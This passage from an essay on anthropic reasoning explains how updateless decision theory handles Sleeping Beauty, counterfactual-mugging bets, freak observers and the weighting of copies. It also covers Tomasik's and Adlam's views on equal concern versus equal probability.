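In his later theory, updateless decision theory, an agent decides in advance what to do after each possible observation and sticks to that plan. *another attempt to explain udt* sums up what this means for Beauty: "You're all your copies at once." Until she learns the day, she can act as if it were both Monday and Tuesday.

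The plan can require odd behaviour. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails it asks you for one cookie, and after heads it gives you three if it predicts that you would have handed one over after tails. If your policy is to hand over the cookie, you gain one cookie on average. An updateless agent therefore hands it over even when it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing back.

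Tomasik adopted the same picture in 2015. He thinks that when you make a choice, you are best understood as a program, and every computer or brain that runs it carries out your choice. You then don't need to divide probability among identical copies. Suppose you measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 K. Some of your copies are ordinary observers, and others are freak observers in a universe where the true temperature is 3.1 K. You should act on 2.7 K, because your ordinary copies can do some good with the right figure, while the freak observers soon vanish.

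Tomasik found one puzzle that this doesn't solve. Suppose 100 computers run program A and two run program B, and neither program can tell which it is. You are not all 102 copies at once, and he doesn't know what probability each program should assign to being A. Agents therefore still need probabilities over their possible positions when the copies differ in a way they can't detect.

### Expectations, tests and weights

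A person about to be copied can use a policy to decide which contracts to sign, but not to work out whether to expect a white room or a garden. According to Rice's page on *UDASSA*, updateless decision theory does not give Beauty a probability of heads. It gives only decisions, once someone has specified a bet and her values.

*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* tries to recover expectations by having players go through many rounds of possible copying and keep their memories. A player who began sure of SSA but kept finding that they had a copy would feel pressure to switch to SIA, and the post looks for an updateless justification of that switch. These memories also count against Adlam's claim that no one can see more than one outcome of a pure case, since each player remembers many. But every possible record of outcomes belongs to some player, so calling any record typical requires weights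 on the players.

How strongly a measurement supports a theory also comes to depend on what observers value. Suppose two theories are equally probable and describe universes with equally many observers. Under the first, 99% of observers measure 2.7 K, and under the second, 1% do. Those who measure 2.7 K must bet on one of the theories. If they want as many of themselves as possible to be right, they should back the first at odds of up to 99 to 1. But suppose they only want to help a charity in their universe, which gets a single payment if they back the right theory. Then they should bet at even odds, as if they had measured nothing, because both universes contain people who measured 2.7 K. It is hard to accept that the evidence for a theory depends on how a bet pays out.

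The approach also takes the weights on worlds as given. In Beauty's case the coin toss supplies them, but there is no similar chance process for rival cosmologies. A simplicity prior over worlds could supply the weights, though it depends on the programming language. If, as Dai suggests, the weights express how much someone cares about each world, then people with different weights care about different things and neither can be mistaken. This removes the need to justify a prior by giving up the idea that some priors are better guides to the truth.

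### Equal concern in place of equal odds

An agent that doesn't use self-locating probabilities can still hold a version of the Copernican principle, partly as a matter of values. Impartial laws still belong to the third-person prior. Instead of assigning equal odds to being each copy, the agent counts each copy's gains equally, wherever the copy is. A choice about how many other people to include when averaging replaces the assumption that the agent is typical.

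Exact copies have to be impartial in one respect, because they run the same program on the same evidence and so none of them can choose a policy that helps only itself. But they can still agree to favour the heaviest copy or the one in room 1, and Adlam sees nothing irrational in that. Tomasik objects on moral grounds to weighting people by how easily a program can locate them, because he thinks the same computation should count equally wherever it runs. Evidence could count against the belief that the Earth stands still, but no discovery about the universe could correct an agent that rejects equal weighting, because that agent has different values.

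Equal concern also does not determine the most Beauty should pay for the coupon. She can treat her two wakings after tails equally either by adding their gains, which allows her to pay up to 2/3, or by averaging them, which allows only up to 1/2.
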